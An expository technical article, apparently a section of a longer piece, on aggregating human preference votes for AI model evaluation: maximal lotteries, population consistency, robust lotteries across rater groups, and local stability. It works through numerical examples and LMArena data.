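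We can't tell from the margins whether x is a good answer. If a and b are opposing answers to a political question, the margins would be the same whether x is a careful account of both positions or an evasive reply that most raters find useless but still rank above the answer they oppose. If the developer can give the two groups different models, a compromise may be unnecessary, because two thirds of each pool prefer their own pool's choice to x.

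### The pooling weight can decide the outcome

*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* illustrates the effect of weights with three language models and two groups of users, one writing in English and the other in Spanish. The groups disagree only about models 1 and 3. If α is the weight of the English group, the margins are:

| Margin | English | Spanish | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 over model 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
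| Model 2 over model 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Model 3 over model 1 | −0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6(1 − 2α) |

Model 1 is the English group's Condorcet winner. The Spanish group's preferences form a cycle, so its lottery is uniform. When α is below 1/2, the merged margins also form a cycle, and the formula for three-response cycles gives the three models probabilities in the ratio 1 : (1 − 2α) : 1. When α is above 1/2, model 1 beats both others and wins with certainty.

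| English weight α | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.25 | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| 0.49 | 49.5% | 1.0% | 49.5% |
| 0.51 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Moving two percentage points of weight from one group to the other doubles the probability of model 1 and eliminates model 3. At exactly α = 1/2, models 1 and 3 tie. Model 2 must then have probability 0, because model 1 beats model 2 and would therefore beat any lottery that included it. Model 1 must have at least as much probability as model 3, or model 2 would beat the lottery. The maximal lotteries are therefore all the mixtures of models 1 and 3 that give model 1 at least half, including the limits as α approaches 1/2 from either side.

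The probability of model 3 rises from 33% to almost 50% as the English group's weight rises from 0 to 0.49, even though that group ranks model 3 last. Model 2 is in the lottery to offset model 3's advantage over model 1, so model 2's probability falls as that advantage shrinks. Models 1 and 3 split the freed probability equally as long as model 3 has any advantage over model 1.

A developer who wants the two groups to count equally would set α to exactly 1/2, so the tie is not a remote possibility in this example. Three raters per group can reproduce it, with margins of 1/3 instead of 0.6 and the same lotteries. In the English group, two raters rank 1 over 2 over 3 and one has the reverse ranking. The Spanish group is the familiar cycle, with one rater each for 1 over 2 over 3, 2 over 3 over 1, and 3 over 1 over 2. (Margins of 0.6 all the way round a cycle would require some raters with inconsistent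 preferences, because a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three steps.)

Adding any seventh rater breaks the tie. If that rater prefers model 1 to model 3, model 1 wins with certainty. Otherwise, model 1 wins with probability 60%, 33% or 20%, depending on where the rater ranks model 2.

With real data, the jump will usually occur at a weight other than 1/2. For example, if the English group preferred model 1 to model 3 by only 0.2, the merged majority would change direction at α = 0.75. A developer can find such points by computing the weights at which each merged margin changes sign.

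In practice, majorities in different groups do sometimes prefer different models. The same paper takes votes from LMArena, a public leaderboard where users compare language models, and groups them by the language of the prompt. It measures how often two different language groups, drawn at random in proportion to their share of the data, prefer opposite models. For the five pairs of models with the most disagreement, this happens 42% to 47% of the time, mostly because English and non-English prompts give different results. The mix of languages may therefore affect which of those models wins the merged vote.

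Some rules avoid the jump, including random dictatorship, which averages the pools' lotteries so that shifting two percentage points of weight changes any probability by at most two points. Brandl and colleagues describe majority rule and this proportional rule as the two natural extremes for a choice between two responses. They also cite a 1977 comparison by Fishburn and William Gehrlein, in which majority rule gave voters higher expected satisfaction.

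### Near-agreement is nearly preserved

The jump in the English and Spanish example looks less alarming given how little a developer loses by using the wrong lottery. At α = 0.49, a developer who always uses model 1 loses only to model 3, by a margin of 0.012, which is a win rate of 49.4%. At α = 0.51, the lottery for α = 0.49 loses to model 1 by about the same amount. The probabilities change sharply because the choice between models 1 and 3 hardly matters to the merged pool near the tie, although it matters a great deal to each group separately.

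The largest expected margin by which any response beats a lottery p is the lottery's exploitability, e(p). It is zero when p is maximal and positive otherwise. Let e'(p) and e''(p) be the exploitabilities of the same lottery in two separate pools, and let λ be the weight of the first. Then in the merged pool

e(p) ≤ λe'(p) + (1 − λ)e''(p).

As in the proof of population consistency, the expected margin of any response y over p in the merged pool is the weighted average of its margins in the two pools. Those two margins are at most e'(p) and e''(p), so the merged margin is at most the right side for every y, including the one that beats p by the most. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* uses essentially the same inequality in one of its proofs. Population consistency is the special case in which both terms on the right are zero.

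The bound answers an earlier question about pools whose lotteries are close but not identical. In one example, the first pool has 300 raters divided equally among the rankings a over b over c, b over c over a, and c over a over b. The second pool has 300 raters divided equally among the three reversed rankings, except that one rater switches from c over b over a to a over c over b. The first pool selects the uniform lottery, and the second gives a, b and c probabilities of 33.3%, 34% and 32.7%. In the merged pool, b and c tie, and a beats each of them by 301 votes to 299, so a wins with certainty.

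So even when two pools select nearly the same lottery, the merged pool can select a completely different one. But the uniform lottery remains almost as good as the new choice. Its exploitability is 0 in the first pool and 0.0044 in the second, so it is at most 0.0022 in the merged pool. Here it is exactly 0.0022, which corresponds to a win rate of 49.9% against a. A developer who already deployed the uniform lottery would have little reason to replace it.

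When the pools disagree strongly, the bound is much less informative. In the English and Spanish example, always using model 1 has exploitability 0 for the English group and 0.6 for the Spanish group. At α = 0.49 the bound is therefore 0.306, but the true value is 0.012. The bound doesn't account for the English group's preference for model 1 over model 3, which nearly cancels the Spanish group's opposite preference. For the uniform lottery, however, the bound is exact at every weight. That lottery has exploitability 0.4 for the English group and 0 for the Spanish group, and model 1 beats it by 0.4α in the merged pool.

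The bound is most useful to a developer who doesn't know the right weights. The weighted average can't exceed the larger of the two exploitabilities, so a lottery that loses by at most 0.04 in each pool has a win rate of at least 48% against any response, whatever the weights. Like population consistency, the bound requires each pool's weight to be the same for every pair of responses.

### Can a group lose by being included?

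Suppose a developer has comparisons from one group and is deciding whether to add a second. Under many voting rules, adding the second group's votes can make the result worse for that group. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that every deterministic rule that always selects the Condorcet winner sometimes gives a voter a better result if they don't vote, a problem known as the no-show paradox.

To ask the same question about lotteries, we have to define when a rater prefers one lottery to another, because a ranking of single responses doesn't settle this. Brandl, Brandt and Hofbauer (2019), in *Welfare Maximization Entices Participation*, use pairwise comparison. A rater prefers lottery p to lottery q if, when one response is drawn from each, the one from p is more likely to be the better of the two than the worse. Adding up the difference between these two probabilities over a group's members gives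 the group's expected margin of p over q.

By this measure, no pool loses by being included. Let q be the lottery selected for the second pool alone and p the lottery selected for the merged pool. Since p is maximal for the merged pool, its expected margin over q there is at least 0. Since q is maximal for the second pool, p's expected margin over q in that pool is at most 0. The merged margin is a weighted average of the margins in the two pools, so p's margin over q in the first pool must be at least 0. This holds for pools of any size, however the developer breaks ties.

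Unlike population consistency, this guarantee applies when the pools choose different lotteries. Each pool likes the merged lottery at least as much as the lottery the other pool selects alone. In the six-rater example, everyone in pool 1 prefers x to b, and everyone in pool 2 prefers x to a.

The value of this guarantee depends on how it measures preferences, though. Pairwise comparison ignores how much better one response is than another, and it can produce inconsistent preferences. *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* (Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong, 2022) gives an example with a rater who ranks a, b, c and d in that order. The rater is indifferent between b for certain and an even chance of a or d, and also between that gamble and an even chance of b or c. Yet the rater prefers b for certain to the even chance of b or c.

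On its own, the Spanish group selects the uniform lottery. Including the English group at a weight of 0.49 changes the probabilities to 49.5%, 1.0% and 49.5%. By pairwise comparison, the English group gains nothing, because the extra probability of model 3 exactly offsets the extra probability of its favourite, model 1. The same is true at every weight below one half.

In the version with three raters per group, all three English raters rank model 2 second. Suppose each of them values their first choice at 1, their second at 0.9 and their last at 0. Including the group then lowers each rater's expected value from 0.63 to 0.50. If they valued their second choice at only 0.1, they would all gain. Whether inclusion helps this group therefore depends on how strongly its members prefer one model to another, which the comparisons don't record.

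Brandl, Brandt and Hofbauer also prove a result that doesn't rely on pairwise comparison. One lottery stochastically dominates another if its expected value is higher under every assignment of values that fits the rater's ranking. Under maximal lotteries, no group can get a lottery that is better for every member in this sense by staying out. This holds for the English raters because neither lottery dominates the other for them.

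This second guarantee is fairly weak, because a rule that selects the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise picks a response uniformly at random, also satisfies it. We might instead require that the lottery a rater gets by taking part always dominates the one they would get by staying out. But no rule that always selects Condorcet winners can meet this requirement, even if it uses lotteries, so the no-show paradox returns.

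The version with pairwise comparison singles out maximal lotteries among homogeneous rules that select Condorcet winners. Suppose such a rule selects a lottery p for some pool, although x beats p there. Copying the pool many times doesn't change the result. Now suppose a group joins that contains the exact opposite of every rater in the copied pool, plus one rater who ranks x first. The opposites cancel the original raters, so x becomes the Condorcet winner and the rule must select it. But the opposites prefer p to x, and with enough copies they outweigh the one rater who doesn't, so the group would have done better by staying out.

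A group may also gain nothing from being included. A stricter condition requires that a rater who joins gains whenever a better lottery exists for them. Maximal lotteries fail it because one rater often can't change the Condorcet winner. Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong prove that with four or more responses, no rule meets this condition if it treats all raters equally and all responses equally and never selects a lottery that could be improved for some raters without hurting others, as judged by pairwise comparison. Random dictatorship meets the condition, but it sometimes selects lotteries that could be improved in this way.

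A large minority can therefore end up with nothing, as when 51% of raters prefer a to b. *Rank Maximal Equal Contribution* (2017) notes that maximal lotteries don't satisfy "fair welfare share", which would guarantee each of n raters at least 1/n of the highest expected utility any outcome could give them.

None of this protects the developer from raters who misreport their preferences. In the five-rater pool from the start, a, b and c have probabilities 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. If one of the two raters who rank b over c over a claims to rank c over a over b, the probabilities become 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5. The false ranking moves 2/5 of the probability from that rater's last choice to their second, so they are better off however strongly they prefer one response to another.

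## Is population consistency desirable when some groups are served badly?

Population consistency preserves an outcome that two pools agree on, even when it is bad for many people in both. Suppose 60% of each vendor's raters prefer a to b and the other 40% prefer b. Each pool selects a with certainty, so the merged pool does too, and 40% of the raters never get the reply they prefer.

*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* develops this objection furthest. A maximal lottery computed from pooled votes can look optimal for the whole population but lose badly within one group, as happened in the Spanish group when model 1 won the merged vote. The paper instead proposes the robust lottery, which violates population consistency.

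### The robust lottery

The developer starts with a set of margin matrices, for example one for each group. The robust value of a lottery p is its expected margin in the worst case, when both the matrix and the challenger are as unfavourable as possible:

V(p) = minimum of pᵀMq over every matrix M in the set and every lottery q.

A robust lottery has the highest robust value, meaning that its largest exploitability under any matrix in the set is as small as possible. If the set contains only one matrix, it is an ordinary maximal lottery. The robust value can't exceed zero because every lottery ties with itself, so no lottery can guarantee a win rate above 50%.

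A radius ρ between 0 and 1 controls how much protection groups receive. The developer starts from the usual pooling weights, lets up to a share ρ of the total weight move between groups, and chooses the lottery that does best under the worst weighting that can result. At ρ = 0 no weight moves, so the rule selects the maximal lottery for the pooled data. At ρ = 1 all the weight can move to a single group, so the rule maximises the guarantee for the worst-served group. Linear programming finds the lottery for any radius.

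If we treat the 60% and the 40% as two groups, the calculation gives:

| Radius ρ | Probability of a | Win rate against a in the 60% group | Win rate against b in the 40% group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 75% | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| 0.4 | 62.5% | 31% | 19% |
| 0.6 to 1 | 50% | 25% | 25% |

Up to a radius of 0.1, the smaller group can hold at most half the total weight, so the rule still selects a. With larger radii, b's probability rises until both groups have the same guarantee, which is only 25% because every reply disappoints one group completely.

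### How a robust lottery can lose an agreement

Robust lotteries are not population-consistent when there are three or more responses. The proof merges two sets of matrices by averaging every matrix in the first set with every matrix in the second, using the pooling weights.

The counterexample in the paper's appendix consists of matrices, but three groups of raters can produce them:

| Group | Rankings |
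|---|---|
| X | everyone ranks c over b over a |
| Y | everyone ranks b over c over a |
| Z | half rank b over a over c, half rank a over c over b |

Pool 1 contains groups X and Y, and pool 2 contains group Z and another group with the same preferences as X. The radius is 1, so the worst-served group in each pool is protected.

In pool 1, c beats the lottery by 1 − p(c) among the raters in X, and b beats it by 1 − p(b) among those in Y. The larger of these two losses is smallest when b and c each have probability 1/2, and the lottery then loses by 1/2 in both groups. In pool 2, c again beats the lottery by 1 − p(c) in X, while a beats it by p(c) in Z, so any lottery that gives c probability 1/2 is robust. The even split between b and c is therefore robust in both pools, with a guaranteed win rate of 25%.

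Merging the pools with equal weight produces four averaged matrices. The table compares the even split with a lottery that gives b probability 1/3 and c probability 2/3:

| Averaged groups | Worst margin, even split | Worst margin, 1/3 on b and 2/3 on c |
|---|---|---|
| X and X | −1/2 | −1/3 |
| X and Y | 0 | 0 |
| X and Z | −1/4 | −1/6 |
| Y and Z | −1/4 | −1/3 |

The even split now has a robust value of −1/2 and the new lottery has −1/3, so the rule no longer selects the lottery both pools agreed on. Group Y prefers b and group Z prefers a, so their objections partly cancel when we average them. The two groups with X's preferences both want c, so averaging does not reduce their objection, and the best response is to move probability to c.

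Part of the guarantee survives. If two pools share a robust lottery, the merged value v satisfies

v ≥ λv' + (1 − λ)v'',

where v' and v'' are the values of the two pools and λ is the first pool's weight. This holds because the worst margin under an average of two matrices is at least the average of the two worst margins. The shared lottery therefore keeps its own guarantee after the merger, and the rule drops it only because another lottery can guarantee more.

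The bound requires the pools to share a lottery. Suppose a's margin over b lies between 0 and 1 in one pool and between −1 and 0 in the other. The first pool selects a and the second selects b, each with a guaranteed value of 0, but merging the pools with equal weight gives a guaranteed value of −1/4.

Merging preserves the pools' agreement in full if both pools have the same strict robust Condorcet winner. This is a response that wins or ties every contest in every matrix and beats each rival outright in at least one matrix. Each pool then selects that response alone, and so does the merged pool. At radius 1 the condition is hard to meet, because no group may have a majority that prefers another response to this one.

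### Does worst-case choice really conflict with the axiom?

According to *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, population consistency is "not the appropriate invariance notion" for worst-case choice, because merging can change which matrix is worst. This claim seems to have no published reply. Whether the claim is right depends on what the matrices represent.

A developer with few votes might know each pool's margins only roughly and list every matrix that fits the data, so each list contains guesses about a single unknown matrix. The true merged matrix is then the average of one matrix from each list, so averaging is the correct way to merge. Errors in the two pools can offset each other, so it is reasonable for the lottery to change after the merge.

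In the paper's main application, however, the matrices belong to groups of people, and the average of Y and Z matches neither group. The rule is designed to protect the worst-served group, but replacing the even split with the new lottery lowers the guaranteed win rate for Y and Z from 25% to 17%, while raising X's from 25% to 33%.

If the aim is to protect groups, it makes more sense to list all the groups from both pools side by side. At radius 1, a lottery p that is robust for each pool is then also robust for the combined list. The proof is short and appears to be unpublished. A lottery's value over the combined list is the lower of its values in the two pools. Since p has the highest possible value in each pool, no other lottery can have a higher value over the combined list. In the example, the even split between b and c remains robust for X, Y and Z together.

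This argument adds no new assumption about robust lotteries. The paper derives its rule from three requirements, one of which is that a developer who is unsure which of two sets is correct should use the lower of the two guarantees. The claim about population consistency is therefore too broad, because full worst-case protection conflicts with the axiom under one way of merging and satisfies it under another.

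At a radius between the two extremes, side-by-side merging can still break an agreement. Suppose the earlier pool, with unanimous groups of 60% and 40%, is merged with a second pool whose groups have the same sizes but favour a and b, respectively, by only 75% to 25%. At a radius of 0.2, each pool assigns probability 75% to a. If we merge the pools equally and list all four groups, a's probability falls to about 69%. This happens because a fifth of the merged weight can move between the two unanimous groups, which creates more extreme weightings than moving a fifth of the weight within each pool. A developer who chooses an intermediate radius as a compromise therefore can't count on keeping the agreement.

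### Votes from two leaderboards

The paper that proposed robust lotteries tests them on two sets of public votes about language models. The first is 37,109 LMArena votes on 23 models, cast between April and July 2025 and grouped by the language of the prompt. Of these, 26,172 had English prompts, and the rest had Polish, Russian or Chinese prompts. The second is HUMAINE votes on 15 models, grouped by the rater's ethnic group. Each lottery was computed from 80% of the votes, and its win rates were measured on the remaining 20%. The results are averages over 200 bootstrap samples (random redraws of the data).

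On LMArena, the lottery at radius 0 concentrates on Gemini 2.5 Pro. As the radius grows, probability moves to other strong models, such as o3 and Llama 4 Maverick. In both datasets, win rates on the held-out votes rise for the worst-served groups and fall modestly for the best-served groups. On LMArena, the gap between training and held-out win rates also shrinks, from about six percentage points at radius 0 to about two at radius 1. This suggests that the ordinary maximal lottery fits more of the noise in the votes than lotteries with a larger radius do.

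In these experiments, the researchers evaluated models that were current in mid-2025. They did not merge separate pools or train a model on either lottery, so the results are evidence about harm to groups but not about how often real agreements are lost.

The evidence that language groups prefer opposite models is also weaker than the headline figures suggest. The rates of 42% to 47% reported earlier for five pairs of models match the chance that two randomly drawn comparisons of a pair come from languages with opposite majorities. That chance can't exceed 50% and doesn't depend on how large the majorities are. In the most disputed pair, Opus 4 won among 54 English comparisons, while Gemini 2.0 Flash won among 17 Polish, 10 Russian and 5 Chinese ones. No language except English had more than 30 comparisons for any of the five pairs.

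Some reversals on this scale would occur by chance. If two models were equally good in every language, all three smaller groups would oppose the English majority about one time in eight, and there are 253 pairs among the 23 models. The improvement on held-out votes is better evidence of real differences, because random errors in the training votes would not recur there. But the earlier caution about self-chosen prompts also applies to these language groups.

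### Worst-case protection in training

Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, independently apply a similar idea to training. They extend Nash learning so that an adversary chooses both the competing policy and the preference probabilities, which must stay within a set radius of the estimates. This radius measures statistical distance, not movable weight, so its values aren't comparable with those above.

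Their results show that too much caution can make a policy perform worse. In 60 artificial games with three responses in a cycle, the robust policy had a better worst case than ordinary Nash learning in every game when the training radius matched the actual uncertainty. But a policy trained for a radius of 0.4 did worse on average than ordinary Nash learning when the uncertainty was only 0.05 or 0.10.

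They also simulated three groups of annotators, who preferred detailed, short or balanced continuations of film reviews. They trained policies on an even mixture of the groups and tested them under hundreds of other weightings. In the main set of runs, the robust policy beat the ordinary one under at least 77% of the weightings at every combination of radii, and larger training radii gave no further benefit. For the mildest shifts, the share fell from 98.6% at the smallest training radius to 93.4% at the largest. The share of weightings that favour the robust policy doesn't measure how well the worst-served group does.

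In a summarisation test with a small language model, the robust policy won five of six comparisons judged by three other language models, with win rates between 58% and 73%. The sixth was close to a tie. None of these tests involved human groups, so it is still unknown whether robust training would help real minorities.

### The case for the axiom

The main argument for population consistency is still that merging two pools gives no reason to overrule a choice both pools make. Ma and colleagues treat it as a practical guarantee for evaluating AI agents.

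A second argument is that the outcome shouldn't depend on how someone divides the raters. With fixed pooling weights on individual raters, a maximal lottery for the merged pool depends only on their votes, while a robust lottery also depends on how they are grouped. If the developer groups the 60% and the 40% by opinion, the robust lottery at radius 1 gives a and b equal probability. If the developer instead groups the same raters by language, and each language group splits 60% to 40%, the robust lottery selects a with certainty. A planner who wants b to have a chance can therefore give it one by choosing the groups.

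Very small groups make the problem worse. Suppose 9,999 raters prefer a, one prefers b, and the developer treats every rater as a separate group. At radius 1, the robust lottery gives b probability 1/2. A smaller radius prevents this, but then someone has to decide how much protection a small group deserves, which statistics can't settle. A radius just large enough to cover sampling error in the group weights, such as the 5% mentioned earlier, would not help the 40% group at all.

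### The case against it as a sufficient test

Population consistency is weak evidence that a rule treats groups fairly, because each pool's choice can already ignore a large minority, such as the 40% who prefer b.

The minority's response gets no probability because maximal lotteries follow the majority whenever there are only two responses, not because of population consistency. Random dictatorship also satisfies population consistency, and it would select b 40% of the time. A developer who objects to the exclusion should question Condorcet's principle, or composition consistency, which leads to the same result in the uniqueness theorem. Giving up population consistency alone would not help, since ranked pairs violates it and still selects a.

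The axiom also doesn't determine which groups deserve protection. Developers have to make that judgement separately. If they have group labels, they can measure a proposed lottery's win rate within each group before deploying it.

### Groups that pooled margins can't reveal

Often the relevant groups are not labelled. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) describes two populations with the same margins for six models, a to f. In the first, 60% of users rank the models from a to f, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. In the second, users fall into ten equal groups with more varied rankings. In both, a beats every other model by 60% to 40%, so the maximal lottery selects a.

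If users can try the top three models, a, b and c, everyone in the varied population has their favourite among them, but 40% of users in the divided population get the three models they like least. No rule that uses only pooled margins can distinguish these populations, so a developer who saves only the margin matrix can't discover the excluded group later.

Haghtalab and colleagues propose local stability, a test that needs no group labels. A set of k models is locally stable if, for every model outside the set, at most 1/k of users prefer that model to all the models in the set. With three models, the limit is one third. In the divided population, 40% of users prefer f to all of a, b and c, so the set of those three is not locally stable. The set is locally stable in the varied population because no user there prefers an outside model to all three.

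A set of models that is locally stable in two rater pools stays locally stable when the pools are merged. The share of merged users who prefer a given outside model to every model in the set is a weighted average of the shares in the two pools, so if neither share exceeds 1/k, the average doesn't either. Protecting large minorities therefore doesn't require giving up population consistency, at least when the outcome is a set of models from which users can choose.

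The proposed algorithm guarantees less than the definition requires. It ensures only that the share who would prefer an outside model is at most about 16/k, which is no restriction for sets of 16 models or fewer. In experiments based on LMArena data, the algorithm did much better than this bound, while the usual Bradley–Terry ranking could violate local stability.

The algorithm also needs several comparisons from the same rater, and the number grows roughly in proportion to k. Halpern and colleagues explain why one comparison per rater may not be enough to protect minorities. When raters split evenly between two responses, they may all be nearly indifferent, or they may belong to two camps with strong opposing preferences. One comparison per rater can't distinguish these cases, but two are enough under mild assumptions about how preferences are structured.
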